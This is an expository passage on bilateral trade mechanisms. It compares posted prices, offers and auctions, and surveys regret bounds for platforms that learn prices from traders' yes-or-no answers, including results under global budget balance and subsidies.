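The buyer accepts with probability (1 − s)/2, and the seller's margin on a sale is also (1 − s)/2, so the seller expects (1 − s)²/4. Averaged over all sellers, this is 1/12. The buyer expects (1 − s)²/8, which averages 1/24. The total is again 1/8. An agent making the offer for the buyer would offer b/2, and the buyer would then expect 1/12 on average and the seller 1/24.

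| Procedure | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total per meeting | Share of efficient gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary posts $50 | $6.25 | $6.25 | $12.50 | 75% |
| Seller's agent makes the offer | $8.33 | $4.17 | $12.50 | 75% |
| Buyer's agent makes the offer | $4.17 | $8.33 | $12.50 | 75% |
| Split-the-difference auction | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 | 84.4% |

Whom the agent serves changes how the gains from trade are divided here, but not their total. In each of the first three cases a quarter of meetings end in a sale, though different pairs trade. A $40 seller and a $60 buyer trade at a posted price of $50, but not when the seller's agent asks $70. A $60 seller and a $90 buyer trade when the seller's agent asks $80, but not at the posted price.

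A posted price, which gets only a yes or no from each side, yields about $1.56 less in total gains per meeting than an auction, which gets a bid from each. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $10 and the buyer would pay up to $45. They could gain $35 by trading, but the buyer refuses the posted price of $50. In the auction, the seller asks $31.67, the buyer bids $38.33, and they trade at $35. But the auction achieves this only if both sides know the distributions of reservation values and settle on the right equilibrium, whereas anyone can answer a posted price correctly. A seller's agent that can make a final offer also has no reason to prefer the auction, since the offer brings the seller $8.33 on average and the auction $7.03.

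### How badly a simple price can do

The 75 per cent depends on the uniform distribution. Worst-case results for other distributions measure either welfare or gains from trade, which are easy to confuse. Welfare is the item's value to whoever ends up with it, while gains from trade count only the improvement over leaving it with the seller. In the standard example, average welfare is 1/2 if the seller always keeps the item and 2/3 if trade is efficient. Never trading therefore achieves 75 per cent of the efficient welfare but none of the gains from trade.

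Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best fixed price secures at least 73.8 per cent of efficient welfare for any independent distributions, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. In the hardest cases, nearly all buyers have ordinary values, a very few have enormous ones, and sellers' values are spread over the ordinary range. Many sellers then refuse a price low enough for ordinary buyers, and only the rare high-value buyers accept a price high enough for every seller. By Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem, the same limit applies to every budget-balanced procedure with dominant strategies.

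Procedures with weaker incentive requirements can guarantee more welfare. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) guarantee 74.6 per cent of the maximum welfare by letting the buyer make an offer subject to a reserve price. Babaioff and colleagues report that the best Bayesian procedure guarantees about 88.8 per cent.

A fixed price cannot guarantee any constant share of the gains from trade. An example in Blumrosen and Dobzinski's *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) has values between 0 and t, with most sellers near the top of the range and most buyers near the bottom. Trade is rarely worthwhile, and when it is, the two values usually lie only a unit or so apart and can be almost anywhere in the range. A fixed price allows trade only when it falls between the two values. Efficient gains are proportional to about t − 2, while the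 gains at any fixed price are at most about 2 on the same scale. The best fixed price therefore achieves about 24 per cent of the efficient gains when t = 10 and about 2 per cent when t = 100.

At t = 10, trade is worthwhile in only about one meeting in 2,400, and the price still does well on welfare because the seller should usually keep the item. Lin and colleagues calculate how the guarantee falls as the efficient gains from trade shrink relative to the item's average value to the seller. The best price secures at least 54 per cent of the gains when they equal that value, 36 per cent when they are a tenth of it, and 26 per cent when they are a hundredth.

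An offer from one side adapts to that side's value, but the side making it may risk losing the sale to get a better price. Suppose every seller values an item at 10 cents, and the chance that a buyer values it at u dollars or more is 1/u, for u from 1 to 100. Asking $1 gives the seller a certain gain of 90 cents. Asking $100 succeeds only once in a hundred times but gives an average gain of 99.9 cents, the highest of any price. The seller therefore asks $100, and 99 meetings in 100 end without a sale, even though every buyer values the item more than the seller does. Efficient trade would create an average gain of about $5.51 per meeting, and this offer achieves 18 per cent of it.

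The seller's offer is safer when the distribution lacks such a long tail of rare, eager buyers. Fei showed that the offer secures at least 58 per cent of efficient gains if the buyers' hazard rate (the density at a value divided by the share of buyers above it) never falls as values rise. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) compares this with 72.5 per cent for the best Bayesian procedure.

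Tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer protects against the worst cases. In the 10-cent example, a buyer who makes the offer proposes 10 cents and always gets the item, so the coin toss secures about 59 per cent of the efficient gains on average. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) prove in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* that it always secures at least 1/e, or 36.8 per cent. Shang and Chen (2026) construct distributions in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* for which it secures only 43.7 per cent, so the exact guarantee lies between these two figures. The best Bayesian procedure guarantees half of the efficient gains.

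All these offers require knowing how the other side's values are distributed, and choosing the best fixed price requires knowing this for both sides. Blumrosen and Dobzinski show that knowing only the median of the sellers' values is enough to secure at least half of efficient welfare by posting that median as the price, whatever the buyers' values are.

McAfee proves a guarantee for gains that an intermediary can read from acceptance rates alone. With F₁ and F₂ again denoting the probabilities that the seller's and buyer's values are below a given price, the gains at price p are

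F₁(p) ∫ₚ^∞ (1 − F₂(t)) dt + (1 − F₂(p)) ∫₀ᵖ F₁(t) dt.

The sum of the two integrals is at least as large as the efficient gains, ∫ F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) dt, because each integral leaves out a factor that is at most 1. The price therefore secures a share of the efficient gains at least as large as the smaller of F₁(p), the share of sellers who accept it, and 1 − F₂(p), the share of buyers who do. If 60 per cent of sellers and 55 per cent of buyers accept $50, that price secures at least 55 per cent of the efficient gains, even if the intermediary knows nothing else about either side.

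## Learning a price from a stream of strangers

An intermediary can find such acceptance rates only by making offers. Suppose a platform for used bikes introduces one new seller to one new buyer in each round. It posts a single price to both, the bike is sold if both accept, and neither returns. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked how closely such a platform can match, over many rounds, the results of an intermediary that knew the market from the start.

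### Why strangers answer honestly

The price in each round depends only on answers from earlier rounds, so each buyer and seller faces a final offer. If a buyer's refusal leads the platform to lower its price, someone else benefits. The platform can learn from people's answers because it never uses an answer against the person who gave it.

This works only if the traders really are strangers. A driver who works for a ride-hailing platform every day may refuse low fares, hoping to raise tomorrow's, and a dealer who buys ten bikes through ten accounts has a similar reason to refuse high prices.

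The platform could also ask both parties for their exact values after the round, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call full feedback. By then the price is fixed, so nobody gains or loses by lying. A false yes or no, by contrast, can make a person miss a good trade or commit them to a bad one. Results for full feedback therefore rely on people telling the truth without any incentive to do so.

A platform that sees only yes-or-no answers cannot measure how much value each trade creates, whereas a shopkeeper knows exactly how much money each sale brings in. When a buyer and a seller both accept $50, the platform knows that the trade was worthwhile, but not whether it created a gain of $1 or $90.

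### How much the learning costs

Write gₜ(p) for the gain that a price p would create in round t, which is b − s if p lies between the two values and zero otherwise. If the platform posts Pₜ in round t, its regret over T rounds is

R_T = maxₚ E[Σ gₜ(p) − Σ gₜ(Pₜ)].

Regret is measured against the best fixed price. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the platform eventually does about as well as if it had posted that price all along. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found how fast regret must grow in the worst case, and gave algorithms that achieve these rates where they are slower than T.

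| What the platform sees | How values arise | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both values, after each round | Same distribution every round | √T |
| A yes or no from each side | Same distribution, independent values, bounded densities | T^(2/3) |
| A yes or no from each side | Same distribution, independent values only | T |
| A yes or no from each side | Same distribution, bounded density only | T |
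| Both values, after each round | Chosen by an adversary | T |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. If 1 represents $100, those totals average 10 cents and $1 per round.

These figures leave out constants, which can be large. With full feedback, the platform can post whichever price would have created the most gains over all earlier rounds. After t rounds its estimates are off by about 1/√t, and over T rounds these errors add up to a total proportional to √T. The constant in the published proof is about 1.1 million, so the proven guarantee is meaningless for fewer than a trillion rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues think the constant is larger than necessary, and a conjectured statistical inequality, if true, would bring it below 11.

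### Estimating gains from yes and no

A sale at price p splits the gain into the buyer's part, b − p, and the seller's part, p − s. If the two values are independent, the expected gain is

P(s ≤ p) · E[(b − p)⁺] + P(b ≥ p) · E[(p − s)⁺],

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. This is McAfee's formula in another form. The platform can estimate the two probabilities by posting p repeatedly and counting acceptances. The two averages are harder, because they depend on how far the buyers' values lie above p and the sellers' below it, and no answer to an offer of p reveals that.

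Random prices do reveal it. If U is equally likely to be any price between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls between p and a higher value b is exactly b − p. So

E[(b − p)⁺] = P(p ≤ U ≤ b),

and the platform can estimate the right-hand side by counting. Suppose it posts 10,000 random prices in the standard example. About 1,250 of them will be above $50 and acceptable to the buyer. That is 12.5 per cent, so buyers' values exceed $50 by $12.50 on average, counting those below $50 as zero. The same 10,000 answers give the corresponding figure for $30, which is $24.50, or for any other price. The platform only has to start counting from a different point.

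Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues build their algorithm, Scouting Bandits, on this. Given a million rounds, it posts random prices in the first 10,000. It then uses only 100 evenly spaced prices and chooses among them with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options whose average payoffs are unknown. This method needs a score after every round, but the platform can't see the gain, so Scouting Bandits constructs a substitute. When it posts $50, it scores $12.50 if the seller accepts, which is the buyers' average margin above that price, and another $12.50 if the buyer accepts, which is the sellers' average margin below it.

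The score is often wrong in a single round. If the seller accepts and the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the gain is zero, but the score is still $12.50. The score is right on average over many rounds because the seller's answer carries no information about the buyer's value. At $50, half the sellers and half the buyers accept, so the average score is $12.50, which is the true expected gain at that price.

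The algorithm balances four sources of regret, each of which comes to roughly 10,000, or T^(2/3), over a million rounds. It sets random prices for 10,000 rounds. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√10,000, or 1 per cent, in each remaining round. The best price may fall between two of the 100 it considers, which loses about another 1 per cent per round. Choosing among those 100 prices over a million rounds adds about √(100 × 1,000,000). A simpler method, which estimates the acceptance rates separately at each price on a grid, would have a regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000.

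In the standard example, scouting costs much less than the worst case allows. A random price yields half of the efficient gains on average and the best fixed price yields 75 per cent, so each scouting round loses an average of $4.17. The 10,000 scouting rounds together lose about $42,000, compared with total gains of $12.5 million at the best price.

Some markets require less information. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that when buyers' and sellers' values follow the same distribution, the best fixed price is the mean of that distribution.

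The platform can estimate that mean from the share of sellers who refuse random prices. If prices are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a seller who values the item at 0.6 refuses with probability 0.6, so the expected share of refusals equals the sellers' average value.

In general, though, no algorithm can beat T^(2/3), because the only informative prices may be bad ones. In an example from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, sellers' values cluster near $0, $17, $25 and $67, with about a quarter of sellers in each cluster, and buyers' values cluster near $33, $75, $83 and $100. Prices of $30 and $70 each create a gain of about $43 per meeting. If slightly more sellers are near $0 and fewer near $17, $30 is the better price, and in the reverse case $70 is. But sellers in both clusters accept either price, so posting $30 and $70 never shows which is better. To find out, the platform has to post something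 like $10, which only sellers near $0 accept and which creates a gain of only about $18.

The platform needs about 1/ε² of these bad offers to detect a shift of size ε. If it ignores the shift, it loses an amount proportional to ε in every round. When ε is about 1/T^(1/3), the platform loses on the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds either way.

### Markets that the answers do not reveal

Without a bound on the densities, a good price can be impossible to find. Suppose half of sellers value a bike at $0 and half at $50.37, while half of buyers value it at $50.37 and half at $100. At exactly $50.37 everyone accepts, and the average gain is $50. If the price is slightly lower, the $50.37 sellers refuse, and if it is slightly higher, the $50.37 buyers refuse. Either way, the average gain falls to about $37.50. The platform can use these refusals to narrow the range that contains the best price.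 But if that price could be any real number, no finite series of offers is sure to hit it exactly, and the platform keeps losing about $12.50 per round compared with the best price.

A bounded density rules this out by spreading the values. If the joint density never exceeds M, moving the price by one cent changes the expected gain by at most 4M cents, so a price close to the best one is nearly as good. Real prices also come in whole cents, which makes it possible to find the best price exactly. A milder version of the problem may still arise if people favour round numbers. If $50 is the most that many buyers will pay, a price of $51 does much worse than $50, so a platform would be wise to try round prices.

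The problem also depends on the platform's goal. *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) scores each trade by a mean of the two parties' gains. If a $40 seller and a $70 buyer trade at $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer $5. The ordinary average of these gains is $15, which depends only on the total gain. Their geometric mean is about $11, and it would be zero if either party gained nothing. A platform that maximizes the geometric mean can achieve vanishing average regret for any independent distributions, without a density bound. In the earlier example, every extra sale at $50.37 leaves one party with no gain, so that price no longer has an advantage. If the score gives some credit to trades in which only one party gains, the platform needs the density bound again, and the regret rate is T^(2/3).

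A simplified version of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' example shows another reason independence matters. The example has two markets, each with three equally likely kinds of meeting.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value in market A | Buyer's value in market B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $45 | $70 |
| $30 | $95 | $45 |
| $55 | $70 | $95 |

Markets A and B produce the same pattern of answers at every price. At $40, every buyer accepts and only the $55 seller refuses. At $60, every seller accepts and only the $45 buyer refuses. At $50, a third of meetings end in a sale, a third fail because the seller refuses, and a third fail because the buyer refuses.

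A price of $40 creates an average gain of $35 in market A but only $26.67 in market B, while a price of $60 creates $26.67 in A and $35 in B. A platform that sees only the answers has to guess which price is better, so it loses $4.17 per round on average, however long it continues. The original example spreads these values over small intervals to keep the density bounded.

Posting two different prices solves this. If the platform pays the seller $40 and charges the buyer $80, a third of meetings end in a sale in market A and none do in market B. The platform keeps the difference, so it needs no subsidy. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use pairs of prices like this to explore, then settle on a single price for the remaining rounds. Their method has regret of about T^(3/4) even when values are correlated, provided the density is bounded. The only feedback it requires is whether each sale happened.

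If the platform must always post the same price to both sides, seeing only whether each meeting ends in a sale is not enough to find the best price. In the standard example, half of sellers and half of buyers accept $50, so a quarter of meetings end in a sale at that price. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct another market with independent values, in which 51.6 per cent of sellers and 48.4 per cent of buyers accept $50. A quarter of meetings again end in a sale, and the two markets have the same frequency of sales at every other price as well. But $50 is not the best price in the second market, and a platform that sees only sales can't tell the two markets apart.

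An adversary can defeat the platform even with full feedback. In each round, the adversary chooses either a $0 seller and a buyer close to $50, or a seller close to $50 and a $100 buyer. It knows the platform's algorithm and picks the pair that the platform's price is more likely to miss, so the platform misses at least half of the trades, each worth about $50. The adversary also adjusts the values near $50 in ever smaller steps, which ensures that a single price would have worked in every round. Compared with using that price throughout, the platform loses about $25 per round.

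This comparison is demanding because nobody could have identified that price in advance. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Dependent Regret Rates for Profit Maximization in Multilateral Trade*, mention two ways to make it easier. Azar and colleagues compared the platform with half of the gains from the best price, and other researchers made average regret vanish again by requiring the adversary to choose values with some randomness.

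### Learning for profit

An intermediary that wants profit has an easier task. It offers p to the seller, charges the buyer q and earns q − p on each sale, so it can work out its profit from the single bit that shows whether a sale happened. It can also find a good price without hitting the ideal one exactly, because offering the seller a dollar more than the ideal keeps every sale and reduces profit by only a dollar on each. Correlation between the buyer's and seller's values doesn't make the task harder, because profit depends on how often both accept, which the intermediary can observe, and not on how much they gain.

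*Optimal Regret for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi, November 2026) proves that one-bit feedback is enough for a regret of about T^(2/3) relative to the best fixed pair of prices, for any joint distribution of values. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Brüstle, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same rate even when an adversary fixes the values in advance. This rate cannot be improved in general. If every seller values the item at zero, the problem becomes that of a shop setting one price for a stream of customers, and Kleinberg and Leighton showed in 2003 that regret of about T^(2/3) is unavoidable there. Learning two prices therefore has the same regret rate as learning one.

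The obvious method treats every pair of prices on a grid as a separate option, and its regret is about T^(3/4). It wastes information, because a seller and a buyer who accept $40 and $60 would also have accepted $45 and $60. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the intermediary can use such connections to estimate every pair's acceptance rate to within one percentage point in about a million offers, compared with about a hundred million if it estimates each pair separately. But many of those million offers go to pairs that earn little. *Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*, published in July 2026 by the same three researchers, reduced this waste with an early round of pruning and achieved regret of about T^(7/10).

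The November algorithm of Castiglioni and colleagues prunes in phases, each of which measures the surviving pairs more precisely and then drops those that clearly earn less. The efficient way of estimating acceptance rates needs a complete grid, but pruning leaves gaps in it. The algorithm therefore keeps some pairs that it has measured as slightly worse than the best, because offering them helps it measure the others. A phase with precision ε takes about 1/ε³ offers, each of which loses about ε, so the phase loses about 1/ε² in total. Stopping when ε reaches 1/T^(1/3) gives the rate of T^(2/3).

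The intermediary can learn faster when the traders' values meet certain conditions. Brüstle and colleagues achieve regret of about √T when the values are independent and satisfy a hazard-rate condition on each side, as uniform values do. Under the weaker condition that the bracketed terms in Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula never fall as values rise, the best achievable regret is about T^(3/5). For a shop with one price, both conditions give √T. Bacchiocchi and colleagues consider values that can take only K levels on each side, which the intermediary does not know in advance. Their algorithm has regret of about K√T, or about 5,000 for five levels and a million rounds.

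Better learning of this kind can leave the traders worse off. In the standard example, an intermediary that pays sellers p and charges buyers q, both in hundreds of dollars, expects a profit of (q − p) · p · (1 − q). Its profit is highest when it pays $33.33 and charges $66.67. At those prices, one meeting in nine ends in a sale. The intermediary earns an average of $3.70 per meeting, and the buyer and seller expect $1.85 each, compared with $6.25 each at a single price of $50. Total gains average $7.41 per meeting, 44 per cent of the gains from efficient trade.

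A seller's agent that learns from a stream of buyers has the same incentive, and it keeps turning away buyers who value the item more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's broker earns $4.17 per meeting by adjusting each side's price to the other side's report, which is more than it could earn with any pair of fixed prices. Di Gregorio and colleagues show that an intermediary that receives reported values can learn the most profitable dominant-strategy procedure with a regret of about √T, even if the values are correlated. Against an adversary, it can't guarantee more than two-thirds of that procedure's profit.

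### The best fixed price and efficient trade

In the long run, an intermediary with vanishing average regret does only as well as the best fixed price. In the standard example, if regret were exactly T^(2/3), the intermediary would capture 69 per cent of the efficient gains over a million meetings and 74.4 per cent over a billion. Its share would approach but never exceed the 75 per cent that a price of $50 achieves.

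Learning from a stream of strangers makes up for not knowing the distributions of buyers' and sellers' values. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that whoever designs the procedure already knows both distributions exactly, and it still rules out efficient trade. However many strangers an intermediary has watched, it doesn't know the values of the two people in front of it, and they have the same reasons to misstate those values as they would have had in the first round.

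The theorem accounts for 15.6 of the missing 25 percentage points, since no unsubsidized, voluntary procedure can exceed 84.4 per cent. The other 9.4 are lost by using a posted price instead of the best Bayesian procedure. An intermediary could try to learn that procedure. Shi, Liu and Wan (2026), in *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade*, calculate how many observed values this takes. For well-behaved distributions on a range of $100, the intermediary needs on the order of 10,000 values from each side to come within $1 per meeting of the best attainable gains, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

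The sample has to consist of actual values, which yes-or-no answers don't supply. A procedure that breaks even on the sample may still run a deficit in the real market, so Shi and colleagues require a surplus on the sample large enough to absorb the error.

In other markets the gap is much wider. In Blumrosen and Dobzinski's example with values between 0 and 100, even an algorithm with zero regret would secure only about 2 per cent of the efficient gains. Low regret is weak evidence of efficiency unless we also know what share of those gains the benchmark achieves.

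The best fixed price can also be a poor benchmark among posted prices. According to *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade* (Lunghi, Piccinato and colleagues, 2026), an intermediary that may use profits from some rounds to cover losses in others can create up to twice the gains as the best fixed price. Against that benchmark, every algorithm designed to match the best fixed price has regret proportional to T in the worst case.

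## Balancing the budget over many trades

Global budget balance lets a platform that has made $5 on one bike sale spend it on the next, by paying the seller $50 and charging the buyer $45. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proposed this condition for repeated trade between strangers in *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (2023). They showed that it lets a platform match the best fixed price in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the values. This is impossible when the budget must balance in every trade. The adversary may know the algorithm but must fix all the values before the first round.

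In this model, the platform starts with no money and cannot offer a subsidy larger than its current balance. It could not safely borrow against future profits. If it were $10 in debt, the adversary could send only buyers and sellers who value the bike at nothing, and the platform would never earn the money back.

### Why a small subsidy makes learning easier

In the earlier market, everyone accepts a price of exactly $50.37, but half of sellers refuse anything lower and half of buyers refuse anything higher. If the platform pays sellers $51 and charges buyers $50, everyone still accepts and the average gain is the same $50, but the platform loses $1 per sale. There are only 100 pairs of neighbouring whole-dollar prices between $0 and $100, and one of them works wherever the best price lies.

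More generally, the platform can divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal steps and, for each step, consider paying sellers the upper end and charging buyers the lower end. The best fixed price lies in one of these steps. Every trade that would happen at that price also happens at the step's pair of prices, because the seller receives at least as much and the buyer pays no more. The pair also allows some harmful trades, in which the seller values the item up to 1/K more than the buyer does. Over T rounds, the total gains from trade are therefore at most T/K lower than with the best fixed price, and the platform loses at most T/K. Both bounds hold for any sequence of values, even one chosen by an adversary.

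### Earning first and subsidizing later

The platform needs money before it can pay subsidies, so the algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues has two phases. In the first, the platform charges buyers more than it pays sellers until it has saved T^(3/4). In the second, it uses these savings to subsidize trades, paying the seller 1/T^(1/4) more than it charges the buyer. Even T sales at that loss cost T^(3/4), so the savings cannot run out.

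The wide margin in the first phase prevents some worthwhile trades, but there is always a pair of prices that earns the platform a reasonable share of the gains that the best fixed price would create. Suppose the best price is $50, and we group its trades by how much the buyer gains: $25 to $50, $12.50 to $25, $6.25 to $12.50, and so on. About log T groups cover all but negligible gains, so at least one group accounts for roughly 1/log T of the buyers' total gain. If that is the $12.50 to $25 group, the platform can pay sellers $50 and charge buyers $62.50. All the trades in that group still happen, and the platform's $12.50 is at least half of what each of those buyers would have gained. The same argument works for sellers.

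A long first phase therefore does little harm, because the platform saves the money slowly only when the market offers little profit, and such a market has few gains from trade to miss. The platform sees its profit after every round, so it can use a standard bandit algorithm to find a good pair of prices.

In the second phase, the platform has to compare gains that it cannot see. To test a price of $50, it tosses a coin. On heads, it charges the buyer $50 and offers the seller a random price between $0 and $50. On tails, it pays the seller $50 and charges the buyer a random price between $50 and $100. If the seller's value is $20 and the buyer's is $80, the gain from trade is $60, and a sale happens 60 per cent of the time whichever way the coin lands. If either of them would refuse $50, no sale happens. So the chance of a sale equals the gain, in hundreds of dollars, that a price of $50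 would create. For other prices the platform uses a weighted coin, and the small subsidy adds a small error.

This test works for any single pair of values and requires the platform to see only whether a sale happened, whereas the score in Scouting Bandits was right only on average, and only if the two values were independent. To stop the adversary from anticipating the tests, the algorithm divides the rounds into √T blocks and tests each pair of prices once per block, at a random moment. With a million rounds, there are 1,000 blocks and about 32 pairs of prices, which makes about 32,000 tests.

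Saving, testing and the gaps between prices each add regret of about T^(3/4) over T meetings, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a result about the very long run. In the standard example with a million meetings, T^(3/4) is about $3.16 million. The most profitable fixed prices earn $3.70 per meeting, so the platform would need at least 850,000 of its million meetings to save that much. A price of $50 would need no subsidy in the same market. With a billion meetings, the share used for saving falls to about 15 per cent. The proven bound is 1,282 · T^(3/4) · log²T, which is still larger than T when T is 10^26.

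### Faster learning, outside money and interest

*Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm with global budget balance can achieve regret better than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, when the two sides' values are correlated. This holds even if the platform sees each side's answer and the distribution never changes. In the markets used for the proof, the platform can find the best price only by making offers that lose good trades. Subsidies cannot make up for this, because raising the money for a subsidy loses at least as much in gains from trade as the subsidy brings.

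If the two values are independent, Chen and colleagues achieve T^(2/3) regret without any bound on the densities. Jin (2026), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback*, achieves the same rate against an adversary when the platform knows one side's value. This includes a shop that sells its own goods and wants to maximize total gains, not just its own profit.

| What the platform sees | How values arise | Growth of regret with global budget balance |
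|---|---|---|
| Both values, after each round | Chosen by an adversary | √T |
| One side's value and whether a sale happened | Chosen by an adversary | T^(2/3) |
| Only whether a sale happened | Same distribution, independent values | T^(2/3) |
| Only whether a sale happened | Correlated, or chosen by an adversary | T^(3/4) |

All four rates are the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. If the budget had to balance in every trade, regret would grow in proportion to T in each of these cases.

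Outside money can speed up learning. *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* proves that a platform allowed to lose up to T^β, for β between 3/4 and 6/7, can achieve regret of T^(1 − β/3), and that this trade-off is optimal. Losses of T^(6/7) therefore bring regret down to T^(5/7), and more money does not reduce it further. The extra money lets the platform test fewer pairs of prices, because it can start with wider pairs and split a pair into two narrower ones only if that pair lets through too many harmful trades.

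Leaving out constants, the outside money for a million meetings is $13.90 per meeting, and it reduces regret from $3.16 to $1.93 per meeting. In the standard example, $16.67 per meeting would pay for the VCG mechanism, which is fully efficient and requires no learning. Over a billion meetings, the outside money falls to about $5.18 per meeting, so learning compares better with VCG. The buyers and sellers receive the subsidies, but whoever supplied the money does not get it back.

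Ma, Song and Tong (2026) showed in November, in *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest*, that interest on the platform's own profits can replace the outside money. Against an adversary, their platform earns 1/T on its first sale and uses the two-phase method while this money grows. When its balance reaches T, the platform can cover the losses of the faster algorithm and achieves regret of T^(5/7).

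This requires a lot of interest. With a million meetings, the first profit is a hundredth of a cent and the target is $100 million. At 5 per cent a year, money takes about 570 years to grow that much.

A platform needs less interest if values come from the same distribution in every round, even if the buyer's and seller's values are correlated. It can then earn money early with prices it knows are profitable, and later spend the larger sum on subsidized prices it knows are good. In such a market, an interest rate of 1/T per round is enough for the full improvement to T^(5/7). At that rate, money grows about 2.7-fold over the whole period, as much as it would in around 20 years at 5 per cent a year. The same rate brings no improvement against an adversary, who could change the market between the earning and the spending.

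Interest can still be a large source of income for a platform. Ma and colleagues note that Airbnb earned $721 million in interest in 2023, partly on payments it held between a guest's booking and check-in.

### When subsidies can raise the ceiling

So far, subsidies have only helped the platform find the best fixed price. In the standard example, a platform that already knows the market can't use subsidies to do better than that price.

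Suppose the platform sets its prices so that each side accepts with probability u, which means paying sellers u and charging buyers 1 − u. A sale happens with probability u². The buyer's value then exceeds the seller's by 1 − u on average, and the platform keeps 1 − 2u. Per meeting, this gives

gains = u²(1 − u) and profit = u²(1 − 2u).

| Paid to seller | Charged to buyer | Gains per meeting | Platform's profit per meeting |
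|---|---|---|---|
| $33.33 | $66.67 | $7.41 | $3.70 |
| $50 | $50 | $12.50 | $0 |
| $60 | $40 | $14.40 | −$7.20 |
| $66.67 | $33.33 | $14.81 | −$14.81 |

If the platform pays the seller $60 and charges the buyer $40, gains rise by $1.90 per meeting, but the platform loses $7.20. To cover that loss, it needs about two meetings on the terms in the table's first row for every subsidized one. Average gains then fall to $9.78 per meeting, or 59 per cent of the efficient level, compared with 75 per cent at a constant price of $50.

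A Lagrange multiplier shows that no other mix does better. The multiplier puts a value on the platform's money, here 50 cents of gains for each dollar of profit. Adding half of the profit to the gains gives

u²(1 − u) + ½u²(1 − 2u) = (3/2)u² − 2u³,

which is highest at u = 1/2, where it equals 1/8. A dollar of subsidy therefore adds at most 50 cents to the gains, while earning a dollar of profit reduces them by at least 50 cents. Any mix that breaks even has average gains of at most 1/8, the same as the single price. Prices that the two sides accept with different probabilities, u and v, do not help either. The sum becomes uv(3/2 − u − v), and for a given total of u and v, its highest positive value comes from making them equal.

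Subsidies do raise the achievable gains from trade in a market that Bernasconi and colleagues describe. In a version with round numbers, half of the meetings are between a $0 seller and a $45 buyer, and the other half are between a $55 seller and a $100 buyer. Every meeting offers a gain of $45, but no single price works for both kinds, so the best fixed price yields an average gain of $22.50. If the platform pays sellers $55 and charges buyers $45, every meeting ends in a sale and the platform loses $10 each time. It can cover this loss by paying sellers nothing and charging buyers $45 in the other meetings, which earns it an average of $22.50 per meeting. The budget balances if the platform subsidizes 69 per cent of meetings, which raises the average gain to $38.08, or from 50 to 85 per cent of the $45 available.

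This also works when the two values are uncorrelated. If the same sellers and buyers meet at random, the best fixed price achieves 76 per cent of the efficient gains, and the same mix of prices achieves 89 per cent.

In both versions, a modest subsidy allows additional trades with large gains. In the standard example, the added trades are worth too little to justify the subsidy's cost, because the platform must also pay it on every sale that would have happened anyway.

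Bernasconi and colleagues prove that a mix of price pairs can create at most twice the gains of the best fixed price. Suppose a subsidized pair pays the seller $55 and charges the buyer $45. A single price of $55 would also complete any of its trades in which the buyer's value is above $55, and a single price of $45 would complete any in which the seller's value is below $45. Together, these trades create at most twice the gains of the best fixed price. In the remaining trades, both values lie between $45 and $55, so the gain is no larger than the $10 subsidy. Profits from other meetings have to pay for that subsidy, and those profits can't exceed the gains a fixed price would have created there. The limit of two can't be lowered, because the share in the example approaches 100 per cent as the $45 and $55 values move closer together.

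### Learning the best mix

The best mix of price pairs that at least breaks even on average is therefore a more demanding benchmark than the best fixed price. This mix needs at most two pairs, typically one that makes a profit and one that makes a loss.

No platform can match this benchmark against an adversary. In an example from Bernasconi and colleagues, each meeting in the first half offers a trade either between $0 and $33.33 or between $66.67 and $100, at random. Completing both kinds requires a subsidy of $33.33 per sale. Heavy early subsidies are worthwhile if the second half offers a steady profit, but the platform can never repay them if it offers none. The platform has to decide how much to subsidize before it knows which will happen, while the benchmark is calculated from the whole sequence. When the profits arrive, the benchmark averages at least $28.57 per meeting and the platform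 at most $27.78.

The gap in that example is small, but Ma and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee more than half of the benchmark's gains. A platform that matches the best fixed price already achieves half. With strong interest, the guarantee drops to a third because the benchmark can use the interest too.

If values come from the same distribution in every round, the platform can learn the best mix. Lunghi and colleagues achieve regret of about T^(3/4) when the platform sees only whether each sale happens, provided that the joint density of the values is bounded. Without this bound, regret grows in proportion to T, because a slight error in a subsidized price can let in many trades that create no gain but still cost the platform a subsidy. Subsidies remove the need for the bound when the platform is learning the best fixed price, but the bound is needed when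 the benchmark also uses subsidies.

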